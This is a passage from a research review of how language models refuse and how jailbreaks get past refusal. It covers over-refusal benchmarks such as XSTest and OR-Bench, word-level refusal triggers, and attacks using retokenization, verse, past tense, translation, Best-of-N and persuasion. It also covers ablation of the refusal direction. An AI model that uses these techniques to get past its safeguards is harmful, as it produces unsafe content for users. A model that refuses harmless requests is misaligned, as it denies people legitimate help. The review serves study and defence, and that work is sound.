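The weight w_i is the sentence's score. The fitting procedure, LASSO, penalises large weights and sets many of them to exactly zero. This works well when only a few sentences matter, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues found to be common. In one example, they needed only 32 runs for a text of 98 sentences. Deleting each sentence separately would have taken 99, including one for the original text. The assumption that few sentences matter is less safe if a wrapper works by combining many weak hints, as the photo prompt might.

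ContextCite has also been tested on prompt injection, a problem close to jailbreaking in which someone hides an instruction in a document that a model will read. It ranked the hidden instruction as the most influential part of the text more than 95% of the time, for both handwritten and automatically optimised attacks. Finding an injected instruction may be easier than analysing a jailbreak, because a single instruction can specify the whole unwanted answer.

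The formula's main weakness is that it only adds up the separate effects of the parts. Fitting it to all eight rates in the invented example, without the LASSO penalty, gives weights of about 0.65 for the persona, 1.54 for the scenario and 2.32 for the rules. The fitted formula predicts 44% compliance for the scenario and rules together, when the true rate is 60%, and 15% for the rules alone, when the true rate is 10%. Using log-odds does keep the predictions between 0% and 100%. The same fit on the raw rates would predict a compliance rate of −9.5% for the bare request.

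Adding a term for the scenario and rules together would largely fix the problem. But 98 sentences form 4,753 possible pairs, and fitting a weight for each pair would normally take many more runs.

### Attention maps

Language models have components called attention heads, which move information between tokens. When a model produces a token, each head assigns weights to the earlier tokens and takes a weighted average of the information they carry:

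weight(i) = softmax(q · k_i / √d)

The head calculates q from the current position and k_i from token i, both of which are lists of d numbers. Softmax makes the weights positive and makes them sum to one. An attention map displays these weights, which the model calculates anyway, so making one takes almost no extra computation.

A large attention weight doesn't mean that a token caused the output, because the information from that token may be negligible or later layers may not use it. Heads also serve different functions. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) gives the example of a question about the length of a field goal in an American football game. One head gave high weights to the relevant distances, while two others gave high weights to seemingly unrelated words. Averaging the weights across all heads can therefore hide the information from the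 useful ones.

Their method, AT2, learns how much to rely on each head:

score(i) = Σ θ_h × attention_h(i)

where the sum covers every head h in the model. The researchers choose the coefficients θ_h so that the scores predict the effects of deletions on a set of training examples. After that, scoring a new prompt requires no further deletions. Cohen-Wang and colleagues report that AT2 performed about as well as methods that delete text for every new example, at a fraction of the cost. Attention can therefore be useful evidence, but only after researchers have calibrated it against deletion.

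Cross-attention maps extend the idea to images. Many image generators turn random noise into a picture over a series of steps. At each step, cross-attention layers give every region of the picture a set of weights over the prompt's tokens, using the same formula with q calculated from the region. Averaging the weights for one word over all steps and layers gives a heat map of where that word had the most weight. In a picture of a dog on a beach, the map for "dog" usually covers the dog.

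These maps are much less informative about unrequested content. The weights for each region have to add up to one, so if a generator draws a wound that nobody asked for, the map will still link the wound to some token in the prompt. The text encoder also lets each token absorb information from the others, so the state for "photo" could carry the meaning of a nearby "graphic". A better test is to delete the suspected word and generate the picture again from the same noise.

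These maps require access to the model's internal calculations, so outsiders could not have made them for ChatGPT or Grok. Some newer generators process words and image regions in one shared attention layer, so they require a different procedure. For language models, *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) and Kumar and Ahuja's method LOCA go beyond attention and trace influence through internal components.

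### Do the scores predict what deletion does?

Researchers usually test attribution scores by deleting the parts of the prompt with the highest scores and measuring how much the output changes. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) also keeps only those parts and checks whether the original answer stays likely. A third test is to delete random sets of parts and check whether the scores rank the effects correctly.

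ContextCite did well on the first and third tests. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tried it on question answering and news summaries with two models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. With only 32 runs per example, it matched or beat plain deletion, gradients and averaged attention. Averaged attention came close to ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini, so testing it on Llama-3-8B alone would have made it look more reliable than it is.

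Scores can pass the ranking test and still badly misjudge an interaction. In the invented example, adding up Shapley values ranks the eight prompts almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.99, but the same sums predict 26% compliance for the scenario alone, when the true rate is 5%.

Huang and Chan's results are more discouraging. They found that an earlier type of test was unfair because it let some methods keep more of the text than others. Random scores kept 80 words on average, while several gradient methods kept about 20, and the random scores did better on one of the two measures. After correcting for this unfairness, Huang and Chan compared the methods on five datasets using Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

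When Huang and Chan kept the high-scoring words, every method beat random scores on average. The results were much weaker when they removed those words. For one of the two models, random scores did slightly better than raw attention, and for the other, about as well as integrated gradients. Most methods beat random scores only when the test kept or removed more than half of the words. Huang and Chan say this could mean that the methods rank the top words badly, or that the model needs a lot of context to do the task. Their test also sets word embeddings to zero, and this unnatural input may cause some of the measured effects.

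Other recent results look better. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) reports that its method came first on all five deletion and insertion measures in one comparison. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* reports that adding a graph to five existing methods improved the scores in all 40 tests. But researchers who introduce a method also choose the tests, and these papers delete text in different ways, so their results are hard to compare.

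Most of these tests use ordinary tasks such as judging film reviews or answering questions, where the relevant information is often in a few words. A jailbreak wrapper's effect may depend much more on combinations of its parts, which most of the methods handle badly. If a wrapper has few parts, researchers can test every combination directly. For a three-part wrapper, they can write all eight versions as natural prompts, sample several hundred answers to each and publish the full table of rates. Readers can then calculate whichever score they need.

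## Do models refuse because of particular words or because of what is asked?

Some language models refuse to explain how to "kill" a Python process, although this only means stopping a program. Researchers call it over-refusal when a model refuses a harmless request, often because the request contains alarming words. Such refusals suggest that models react to the words themselves, but a model might also misread the question or avoid a whole topic, and the refusal would look the same.

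### Harmless questions with alarming words

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe questions that resemble unsafe ones. Some use words with two meanings or figures of speech, while others ask about crimes in video games, definitions or historical events. The team made small edits to these questions to produce 200 unsafe ones. For example, they changed a question about killing a Python process into one about killing a person. They tested three models, two of them both with and without a system prompt, which is text that a developer places before the conversation.

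| Model | Full refusals of safe questions | Full refusals of unsafe questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B with its original system prompt | 38% | 99.5% |
| Llama 2 70B without it | 14% | 97.5% |
| Mistral 7B with a safety prompt | 9.6% | 87.5% |
| Mistral 7B without it | 0.8% | 23.5% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 97.5% |

What the user asks clearly matters a great deal. Many of the paired questions share their alarming words, and the two columns would be much closer together if only those words mattered. But something else must matter too, because the models refused more than a few of the safe questions.

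Röttger and colleagues attribute the refusals of safe questions to lexical overfitting, or oversensitivity to certain words. They suggest that words like "killing" appeared mostly in harmful contexts during Llama 2's safety training. They could not check this because Meta has not published the training data.

Some of their results don't fit a simple explanation based on trigger words. With its original system prompt, Llama 2 fully refused 24 of the 25 questions that placed violence or crime in a safe setting, such as a video game. It usually recognised the setting but refused anyway. When a question used a figure of speech, it often objected to the literal meaning and then answered the intended question, so it was able to interpret the phrase correctly. Of GPT-4's 16 full refusals, 13 were of questions about fictional characters' private information. These questions contain phrases like "social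 security number" and all ask for private details, so either the wording or the request could have caused the refusals.

Si and colleagues instructed five older models to explain each XSTest question before answering it. With this instruction, Gemma 7B's compliance with the safe questions rose from 52% to 68%, and Llama 3 8B's rose from 86% to 94%. Compliance with the unsafe questions stayed at 2% or less. The questions were the same in both conditions, so the effect of an alarming word depends partly on what the model does before it answers.

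Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) automatically generated a much larger test, *OR-Bench*. A model with few safety restrictions wrote harmful prompts and rewrote each one as five prompts that were meant to be safe. Three other models then voted on whether the rewritten prompts were safe. The benchmark contains 80,000 prompts that passed, about 600 harmful prompts for comparison, and a hard subset of roughly 1,000 safe prompts that at least three leading models had refused.

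Across 32 models from 2023 and 2024, those that refused more of the harmful prompts also tended to refuse more of the safe ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89. We would expect this if the models differed mainly in how cautious they were, but we can't tell from it whether they were cautious about particular words or about what was asked.

Newer models usually refused fewer safe prompts. On the hard subset, the refusal rate for safe prompts fell from 96% for Llama 2 70B to 3% for Llama 3.1 70B. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate fell from 57% to 13% over three versions, but the last version refused only 62% of the harmful prompts. The rate for Google's Gemini models rose from 10% to 88%, and the models became safer.

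Some refusals in the hard subset may be correct. Cui and colleagues estimate that up to about 1.8% of the prompts that passed the vote are harmful. That would be up to about 1,400 of the 80,000, more than the entire hard subset. Leading models would be especially likely to refuse these prompts.

### Adding or replacing one word

Both benchmarks suggest that wording matters, but neither measures how much a particular word contributes. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (*Which Words a Model Fears*, 2026) measured this in eight open-weight models: five sizes of Qwen3.5, up to 27 billion parameters, and one small model each from the Llama, Gemma and Phi families. "Fear" is their term for a word's tendency to make refusal more likely. They usually sampled ten answers to each prompt, and counted an answer as a refusal if the model said anywhere that it would not or could not do what the user asked,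 even if it then complied.

In one experiment, researchers added an unrelated, alarming word to the end of harmful requests that the models often answered. This raised refusal by 10 to 49 percentage points, depending on the model. The smallest Qwen model had the smallest rise and the largest Qwen model had the largest, so a bigger model was not less sensitive to stray words. Qwen3.5-4B could often identify the stray word in a separate conversation, but even in those cases, refusal rose by 33 points.

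In another experiment, they took harmless OR-Bench prompts that the models refused and replaced one word in each with a less alarming synonym. They chose the word by deleting each word in turn and checking the effect on the model's hidden state. The replacement lowered refusal by 3 to 28 points. Replacing an unimportant word in the same prompts changed refusal by at most 2 points, so editing the prompt doesn't by itself explain the drop.

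### A common effect of different words

Zhang and colleagues tested whether different alarming words affect a model in similar ways or each in its own way. They used 96 prompts and 24 pairs of words, each made up of an alarming word and a neutral one of similar length, such as "bomb" and "garden". They appended every word to every prompt and recorded the model's hidden state just before it began to answer.

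For prompt p and word pair w, let D(p,w) be the hidden state with the alarming word minus the hidden state with the neutral word. Taking the difference removes the effect of the prompt itself and of having any extra word at the end. The researchers then divided it into four parts:

D(p,w) = μ + A(p) + B(w) + I(p,w)

Here μ is the average difference over all prompts and words. A(p) is the average for prompt p minus μ, B(w) is the average for word w minus μ, and I(p,w) is the remainder.

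Suppose a hidden state were a single number and we had two prompts and two words. The differences for the first and second words are 5 and 3 in the first prompt, and 3 and 1 in the second. Then μ is 3, A is +1 for the first prompt and −1 for the second, and B is +1 for the first word and −1 for the second. The sum μ + A + B equals the difference in all four cases, so I = 0. If the first word had a large effect only in the first prompt, the term I would not be zero.

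In Qwen3.5-4B, the shared part μ made up 30% of the total squared length, the prompt's part 32%, the word's part 15% and the remainder 23%. Most of the alarming words therefore shifted the hidden state in much the same direction, although the size of the shift depended considerably on the prompt.

To test whether μ generalises, the team calculated it from some of the prompts and words and applied it to others. The alarming word shifted the hidden state along μ in 95% of the new combinations. Larger shifts went with larger rises in refusal, with a rank correlation of 0.65 after the team removed the average effects of each prompt and each word.

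At the position of the alarming word, 70% to 88% of the difference was specific to that word, and it hardly predicted refusal. The part shared across alarming words became larger than the word-specific part only by the end of the prompt, in the middle and later layers. This suggests that the model first represents what the word means and then converts it into something that affects refusal.

The researchers also changed the hidden state directly. Subtracting 1.5μ after an alarming word lowered refusal by 9 to 28 points across the eight models, and adding it to the original prompts raised refusal by 4 to 39 points. Random vectors of the same size changed refusal by at most 2 points, so μ contributes causally to refusal.

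But it explains only some refusals. Qwen3.5-4B refused 89% of the hard OR-Bench prompts, and subtracting three times μ lowered that rate by only 21.5 percentage points. The subtraction affected just one layer and two token positions, so later layers may have partly undone it. Even so, most of these refusals did not depend on this signal at that layer and those positions.

### A ranking of 71,583 words

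Zhang and colleagues used the direction μ to score words without sampling any answers. They appended each of 71,583 words to 48 harmless prompts that Qwen3.5-4B refused, and measured how far the word moved the hidden state along μ. Sexual terms, slurs and words for violent crimes scored highest, while words for styles of writing, such as "poetic" and "whimsical", scored lowest. They made a separate ranking for each of the other seven models, using eight prompts per model.

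The researchers tested whether the ranking, which was made from hidden states, predicts behaviour. For each model, they selected about 40 words from across the ranking and appended them to new prompts that the model refused about half the time. In Qwen3.5-4B, words in the lowest 1% reduced refusal by 16.5 points and those in the highest 1% increased it by 36.7. The rank correlation between a word's score and its effect was 0.92 in this model and between 0.54 and 0.96 in the others.

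The other test replaced words that were a normal part of the request. The researchers used the model's ranking to find the most alarming word in each harmless prompt, then replaced it with the lowest-scoring synonym from a list proposed by another model. Refusal rates fell by 5 to 29 points, compared with 1 to 5 points when they replaced an unimportant word. In a similar test on harmful prompts, refusal rates fell by 8 to 23 points.

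The ranking worked better for finding the word to replace than for choosing its substitute. A randomly chosen synonym lowered refusal on the harmless prompts by 4 to 24 points, and the lowest-scoring synonym lowered it by only 2 to 8 points more. The shift a replacement caused in a prompt's hidden state predicted how much it helped in that prompt, but the difference between the two words' scores did not.

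A word's score also depends on the prompts used to measure it. "Bomb" ranked higher than 97% of words when the researchers appended it to prompts that the model already refused, but higher than only 70% when they used ordinary harmless prompts. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.32. A fixed list of word weights would therefore be a poor model of refusal.

### Words as part of the request

The irrelevant words may have affected how the model interpreted the request. Zhang and colleagues took the ten words with the highest scores on ordinary prompts and appended them to 20 harmless prompts that Qwen3.5-4B almost never refused. The refusal rate was 37 points higher than with neutral words. In 98.6% of those refusals, the model treated the added word as part of the request.

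If someone asks for a packing list and ends with a word for a sexual crime, the model may interpret the request as involving that crime. It would then be refusing because of that interpretation, even though the researchers who ran the experiment had not meant to change the request. This is still a mistake, but a different one from following a rule that the word must always lead to refusal.

The same applies to the words that lower refusal. When the researchers appended a word like "poetic", the model generally answered in that style. A request for something poetic differs from a request for plain instructions, and may well be less dangerous. The ten words that scored lowest on ordinary prompts lowered refusal by 19 points on harmful prompts and by 30 points on harmless ones.

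The researchers had also hand-picked 24 words that they expected to lower refusal, from six classes: containment, authorisation, defence, education, fiction and professional use. No class clearly lowered refusal. The fiction words did best, but their 3-point reduction could have been chance, and the containment words raised refusal by 7.5 points. If refusal depended on a tally of alarming and reassuring words, words about permission should have lowered it. But a single appended word is much weaker than a role-play scene or a full claim of permission, so this result doesn't show that those fail.

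### The same text split into different tokens

A cleaner test would change the model's input without changing the text a person reads. This is possible because the same text can usually be split into tokens in many ways. For instance, a model might normally receive "pancake" as one token, but it could also receive the word as "pan" followed by "cake". Training almost always uses only the standard split.

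*Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob, 2026) tested whether the open model OLMo-2-7B still refuses harmful requests when their text is split into tokens in nonstandard ways. With the standard split, the model gave no unsafe answers. With random splits that added 21 to 40 tokens, 22.8% of attempts produced an unsafe answer. An existing search method found splits that weakened refusal for 40% of the requests.

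The text was identical, so the user's request had not changed, but the model might have understood it less well. To check this, the researchers trained two simple classifiers, known as probes, on the model's hidden states. One distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, and the other identified a harmful request's topic.

| How the harmful requests were split | Harmful requests identified | Topics identified |
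|---|---|---|
| Standard split | 100% | 76% |
| Random splits | 60% | 57% |
| Splits found by the search | 32% | 59% |

Always guessing the most common topic would have been right 35% of the time. Random splits therefore made the topic harder to identify, so part of their effect could come from poorer understanding. But compared with random splits of the same length, the searched splits made the topic no harder to identify and harm much harder to recognise. This is good evidence that the way the text is split can affect refusal separately from meaning, though it comes from one model and only 63 test requests.

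For 80 of the successful splits, the researchers also added a direction associated with refusal to the model's hidden states. The model then refused 79% of them, and its rate of unsafe answers fell to 5%. Adding a random direction instead left that rate at 92.5%. The model could evidently still refuse, but the unusual splits did not trigger a refusal.

Most people who use a chatbot can't choose how it splits their text into tokens, but they can change the tokens by making spelling errors. Eight random character substitutions per request raised OLMo's rate of unsafe answers from zero to 19.5%.

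### Rewording the whole request

Other studies reworded entire requests. In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti and colleagues (2025) had a model turn 1,200 harmful prompts into verse and tried both versions on 25 leading models. The average success rate rose from about 8% in prose to 43% in verse, and in some cases verse succeeded up to 18 times as often. A smaller set of poems written by hand succeeded 62% of the time. These results fit the finding, from much smaller models, that "poetic" is among the words that lower refusal most.

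Changing the tense of a harmful request can also be enough to get a model to comply. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024, *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*) rephrased harmful requests as questions about the past. GPT-4o complied with 1% of the direct requests, but for 88% of them it complied with at least one of 20 past-tense versions. A single rephrasing works less often than that. A question about how people used to do something may sound like a question about history, which XSTest treats as safe. But an answer with usable instructions is just as dangerous whatever tense the question was in.

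Translation should preserve what the user asks for more closely. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) translated harmful English requests into languages with little training text, such as Zulu. GPT-4 complied with fewer than 1% of the requests in English, but with 79% in at least one of several such languages. Translating into widely used languages worked much less often. GPT-4 could therefore understand and answer the translated requests, but it did not refuse them as reliably as the English ones. The paper tested an early version of GPT-4, and later models may do better.

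Even random changes to a request can get past a model's refusal if enough versions are tried. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, made changes such as scrambling letters and varying capitalisation, and tried up to 10,000 versions of each request. They succeeded with 89% of requests to GPT-4o and 78% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These rates are a poor guide to how well any single version works, because even a tiny chance of success adds up over thousands of attempts.

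Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) ran a larger and better controlled experiment on persuasion, reported in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*. They tested seven principles that the psychologist Robert Cialdini identified in human persuasion, including authority, scarcity and shared identity. They asked three reasoning models, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, how to make six regulated substances. For each principle, they compared a prompt that used it with a control prompt of similar length, tone and context. They ran 500 conversations for every combination of principle, prompt type, model and substance, 126,000 in total.

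| Principle | Compliance with control prompt | Compliance with persuasive prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | 47% | 83% |
| Unity | 23% | 45% |
| Social proof | 57% | 76% |
| Authority | 25% | 35% |
| Scarcity | 54% | 63% |
| Liking | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity | 24% | 31% |
| All | 35.3% | 51.3% |

The researchers chose substances for which the models sometimes complied and sometimes refused, so we can't infer from the average rise of 16 points how persuasion would affect requests that models almost always refuse. The commitment condition had the largest effect, but there the model had already answered an easier, related request, so the conditions differed in more than phrasing.

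The control prompts made requests about the same substances to the same models without using persuasion, yet compliance with them ranged from 19% to 57%. That 38-point difference is more than twice the average effect of persuasion. The controls differed in format and setting as well as wording, but the comparison suggests that details nobody intended as persuasion can affect compliance as much as persuasion does. Meincke and colleagues caution that their results are not a ranking of the persuasion principles, because the effects depended heavily on how they worded each one.

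Persuasion can also change what a request plausibly means. A recognised expert who asks about chemistry is more likely to have a legitimate purpose than a stranger. A model can therefore sometimes be right to consider who is asking, but it can't verify the person's identity. Praise or a deadline seems less relevant to whether a request is safe.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

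Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt offered an early explanation of such failures in *Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?* (2023). They argued that jailbreaks exploit two weaknesses, which they called competing objectives and mismatched generalisation.

Competing objectives arise because developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions, and refuse harmful requests. A prompt can make these objectives conflict by making refusal look like a failure to follow instructions, for example by specifying how the answer must begin.

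Mismatched generalisation means that a model's abilities extend to more kinds of input than its safety training does. A model learns to read many languages, codes and styles from its huge initial training set, but its later safety training covers far fewer of them. The model can therefore understand a harmful request in an unusual form without having learned to refuse it in that form.

The results on translation and tokenization fit mismatched generalisation very well, and this explanation also predicts that training on the missing forms should help. Wolf and colleagues tested this by training OLMo to respond to unusual splits of a prompt as it did to the standard split. When the training included harmful prompts, the search method's success rate fell from 40% to 2%, and the model's refusals of safe XSTest questions barely changed. Training on harmless prompts alone lowered the success rate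 only to 31.5%, so learning to read unusual splits was evidently not enough for the model to refuse harmful requests in that form.

The trained models also resisted random character changes that they had not seen in training, giving unsafe answers at most 1% of the time. But protection against another attack, which adds an optimised string of text, depended on the training method and the model, and some versions of OLMo became more vulnerable to it. So closing one gap in the safety training can help with similar inputs, but doesn't necessarily help with others.

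Mismatched generalisation explains less when the prompt is in ordinary English. Safety training must have included some past-tense sentences and may have included some verse. We could explain any successful rewording after the fact by saying that the training included too few examples like it. To make predictions with the theory, we would need a way to measure in advance how far a prompt is from the safety training data, and companies rarely publish that data.

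Over-refusal also looks like a failure of generalisation, but here safety training generalises too far. A model that refuses to kill a Python process, for example, has extended its safety training to a harmless request. A full account has to explain why safety training can generalise too much to familiar words but too little to requests in unusual forms.

The evidence for competing objectives is more mixed. Meincke and colleagues suggest that persuasion works partly because developers reward models for polite and cooperative answers, which would be a case of competing objectives. But they also say they don't know why it works, and their experiment did not vary the training. Hand-picked permission words failed, which suggests that mentioning a reason to comply is not enough to make a model comply. A claim of permission may need to be specific, or to come with an instruction that the model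 would have to disobey in order to refuse.

### How much of the effect is wording alone?

If a reworded prompt gets a different response, we can conclude that wording alone matters only if the request stayed the same. Zhang and colleagues had two other models, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, judge whether each synonym replacement had preserved the request. The judges were often unconvinced:

| Replacements tested | Same request, according to GPT-6 Luna | Same request, according to Claude Haiku 5.5 |
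|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts, word found by deletion | 61% | 79% |
| Harmless prompts, word and synonym found by ranking | 33% | 53% |
| Harmful prompts | 58% | 71% |

According to these judges, many of the supposed synonyms therefore changed the request. About a quarter of the harmful prompts had no suitable synonym, because any word with the same meaning would have named the same harm.

The effect was smaller but did not disappear when the researchers used only the replacements that both judges accepted. Refusal fell by 2 to 16 points for words found by deletion, by 5 to 20 points for those found by ranking, and by 1 to 10 points on harmful prompts. The drop was statistically distinguishable from zero in 19 of the 24 combinations of model and test. No human checked the replacements, and the two judges are models that could make the same mistakes. But together with the tokenization results,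 these drops make it hard to argue that changes in meaning alone explain why refusal falls.

Changing the request has a much larger effect than replacing words with synonyms. In XSTest, small edits that made a safe question unsafe, often while keeping the alarming word, raised GPT-4's full refusal rate by 91 percentage points and that of Llama 2 with its original system prompt by 61. The synonym results come from different models and prompts, so this comparison is rough. A single word can also change the refusal rate most on prompts that a model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers.

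Even μ, which the researchers derived from single words, reflected context. Many safe and unsafe XSTest questions have "kill" as their most influential word, so a keyword detector would give them the same score. Yet a randomly chosen unsafe question had a higher value along μ than a randomly chosen safe one at least 94% of the time.

Fewer refusals also didn't lead to much more harmful content. Synonyms lowered refusal on the harmful OR-Bench prompts by 8 to 23 points, but the share of answers that a separate safety model judged harmful rose by at most 4 points. Many of the answers that replaced refusals must therefore have been harmless, perhaps because the model gave only general information or because the new wording asked for something milder.

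## Does a jailbroken model still recognise that a request is harmful?

A jailbreak could stop a model from refusing in two ways. One is concealment, where the wording around the request keeps the model from detecting the harm, so it answers as it would a harmless question. The other is disconnection, where the model detects the harm as usual, but this no longer leads to a refusal.

Suppose the cooking assistant gives out a pancake recipe because of the chef scene. Its hidden states would resemble those for a permitted dish, such as a salad, under concealment, but would still mark the request as forbidden under disconnection. The user sees the same recipe in both cases, so researchers have to examine the hidden states to tell which happened.

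Concealment depends on what the prompt seems to mean, so wording plays a large role in it. Disconnection is a purer case of override. The evidence suggests that both occur, sometimes in the same jailbreak.

"Recognise" here means only that a model's hidden states differ between harmful and harmless requests, and that changing this difference changes what the model does. The second condition matters because a classifier can find information in hidden states that the model never uses.

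### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They recorded its hidden states at the template tokens, which a chat system inserts after the user's message to mark where the assistant's turn begins. They then subtracted one average from the other:

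r = (mean hidden state for harmful instructions) − (mean hidden state for harmless instructions)

This gives one candidate for every layer and template position. The researchers kept the candidate that best controlled refusal on a separate set of instructions while changing little else. They used it in two ways:

- Adding: h′ = h + r
- Removing: h′ = h − (h · r̂) r̂, where r̂ is r scaled to length one

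If hidden states had only two numbers, the harmful average might be (3, 1) and the harmless average (1, 1). Then r is (2, 0) and r̂ is (1, 0). Adding r to a typical harmless state, (1, 1), gives the harmful average, (3, 1). Removing the direction r̂ from the state (3, 4) gives (0, 4), which leaves the second number unchanged.

The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Removing the direction at every layer and token made them refuse far less often and produce unsafe answers. Adding it at one layer made them refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

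These experiments show that an override is possible. The researchers did not change the prompt or add information about the harmful content, so that content must have come from the request and the model's own knowledge. Llama 3 8B refused to write a defamatory article about a US president, but once the researchers removed the direction, it wrote one that included invented insiders. Permanently removing the direction also had little effect on other abilities. For the largest model in each family, scores on three standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics changed by at most 1.5 percentage points.

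A jailbreak prompt might have a similar effect without anyone editing the model's internals. Arditi and colleagues tested this with an adversarial suffix, which is text that an algorithm had optimised to stop refusal. They added it to 128 harmful instructions for Qwen 1.8B and compared it with random suffixes of the same length. The refusal direction stayed strongly active with the random suffixes, but the adversarial suffix reduced its activation to about the level seen with harmless instructions.

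The eight attention heads that contributed most to the direction normally put most of their weight on the harmful instruction. When the adversarial suffix was added, much of that weight shifted to the suffix. This shift plausibly explains how the suffix worked, but the evidence comes from one suffix and one small model.

This result doesn't show whether the suffix kept the model from recognising the harm or kept it from refusing despite recognising it. The models refused most of the harmful instructions used to compute r and answered the harmless ones, so r could represent harm, refusal or a mixture. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their "refusal direction" might represent something like danger instead. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* subtracts the average for prompts the model answered from the average for prompts it refused. But if most of the refused prompts are also the more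 harmful ones, the same ambiguity remains.

### Harm and refusal at different tokens

To separate harm from refusal, researchers need harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) collected both kinds, without jailbreak wrappers. They had noticed that models refuse harmful instructions much less often if the template tokens after the instruction are missing. This suggested that those tokens matter for refusal, so they compared hidden states at the last token of the instruction with those at the last token of the template.

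At each position, they located the usual cluster of refused harmful instructions and the usual cluster of answered harmless ones. They then checked which cluster the unusual cases were closer to:

| Instruction | Closer cluster at the end of the instruction | Closer cluster at the end of the template |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but answered | Refused harmful | Answered harmless |
| Harmless but refused | Answered harmless | Refused harmful |

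The hidden state at the end of the instruction therefore mostly reflected whether the request was harmful, and the hidden state at the end of the template mostly reflected whether the model was about to answer or refuse. The model could represent a request as harmful at the end of the instruction and still answer it, as disconnection predicts.

Zhao and colleagues then computed a harmfulness direction from the hidden states at the end of the instruction. In Llama 2, its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was about 0.1, so the two were nearly perpendicular. Yet adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests. A researcher who finds a direction that causes refusal therefore can't tell from this alone whether it represents harmfulness or refusal.

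In one experiment, the model is given a description of what a user wants and told to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether this could cause harm. For a request about baking a cake, the model normally answers "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changes the answer to "Certainly", whereas adding the refusal direction generally leaves it at "No". For a request about making a bomb, the model normally answers "Certainly", and subtracting the harmfulness direction changes the answer to "No".

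In the comments on a blog version of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader pointed out that answering "No" to this question isn't a refusal. One of the researchers replied that the direction seems to elicit words that express refusal, which can be "Sorry" in one context and "No" in another. This weakens part of the argument, because if the refusal direction pushes the model towards "No" anyway, the unchanged answer about the cake can't show that the model's assessment of harm stayed the same.

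The bomb example gives better evidence that the harm and refusal directions differ. According to Zhao and colleagues' conference slides, adding the refusal direction there also produces "No", which in this context means that the request could not cause harm. A direction that represented harm should have made "Certainly" more likely. However, the experiment doesn't show that the refusal direction leaves the model's assessment of harm unchanged.

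Jailbreak prompts generally moved the hidden state at the end of the template towards the cluster of answered requests, but for some of them the state at the end of the instruction remained clearly in the harmful cluster. Zhao and colleagues report that a classifier based on the harmfulness clusters still flagged 75% of the persuasion prompts that had jailbroken Qwen2. Disconnection seems the better explanation for these prompts. The other 25% could be cases of concealment, or the classifier may have missed them.

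Zhao and colleagues also found that training models to accept harmful instructions hardly changed the models' representation of harm. A model can evidently lose much of its tendency to refuse while still distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

### Evidence for concealment

By contrast, He, Wang and colleagues concluded in *JailbreakScope* that jailbroken models mistake harmful requests for safe ones. They tested seven kinds of jailbreak on five models. They trained simple classifiers to separate the hidden states of harmful and safe prompts, then applied them to jailbreak prompts, and found that the jailbreaks shifted the hidden states towards the safe side.

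This work covers a wider range of jailbreaks than most, but its classifiers may have partly learned to detect refusal instead of harm, because models usually refuse the harmful prompts in such a training set and answer the safe ones. When He and colleagues translated the direction their classifiers used into the model's vocabulary, they got words of affirmation and refusal. A shift towards "safe" could therefore mean only that the model was more likely to answer. Training the classifiers on harmful prompts that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused would help to settle this.

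*Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) avoids some of this problem by measuring harmfulness at the end of the instruction, where Zhao and colleagues also found it. Successful jailbreaks lowered the measure in most of the models tested, with the largest drop in Vicuna 13B and a much smaller one in MPT 7B. To check that the direction represented harmfulness, the researchers added it to harmless questions, and the model refused them. That check is weak because adding the refusal direction also makes the model refuse.

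A lower measure of harm also doesn't mean that the model took the request to be harmless. Suppose harmful requests score 10 on average, harmless ones score 0, and a wrapper lowers a harmful request from 10 to 7. The request is still closer to the harmful average. An average fall of this kind is therefore compatible with Zhao and colleagues' result that some jailbreaks leave requests in the harmful cluster.

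Kumar and Ahuja cite an earlier study by Zou and colleagues in which models still represented the request as harmful in 90% of successful jailbreaks. Arditi and colleagues noted that the same study found little change in the representation of harmfulness under adversarial suffixes, which seemed to conflict with their own finding that a suffix suppressed the refusal direction. Both findings can be correct if models represent harm and refusal separately.

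### Different jailbreaks, different mechanisms

Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, compared three kinds of successful jailbreak using separate directions for harm and refusal. One gives the model an unrestricted persona, one has another model repeatedly reword the request, and one disguises the request as computer code. These are their results for a late layer of Llama 3.1 8B:

| Jailbreak | Harm direction while reading the prompt | Refusal direction while reading the prompt | Both directions while writing the answer |
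|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | Active | Suppressed | Strongly active |
| Rewording | Suppressed | Active | Strongly active |
| Code | Suppressed | Suppressed | Moderately active |

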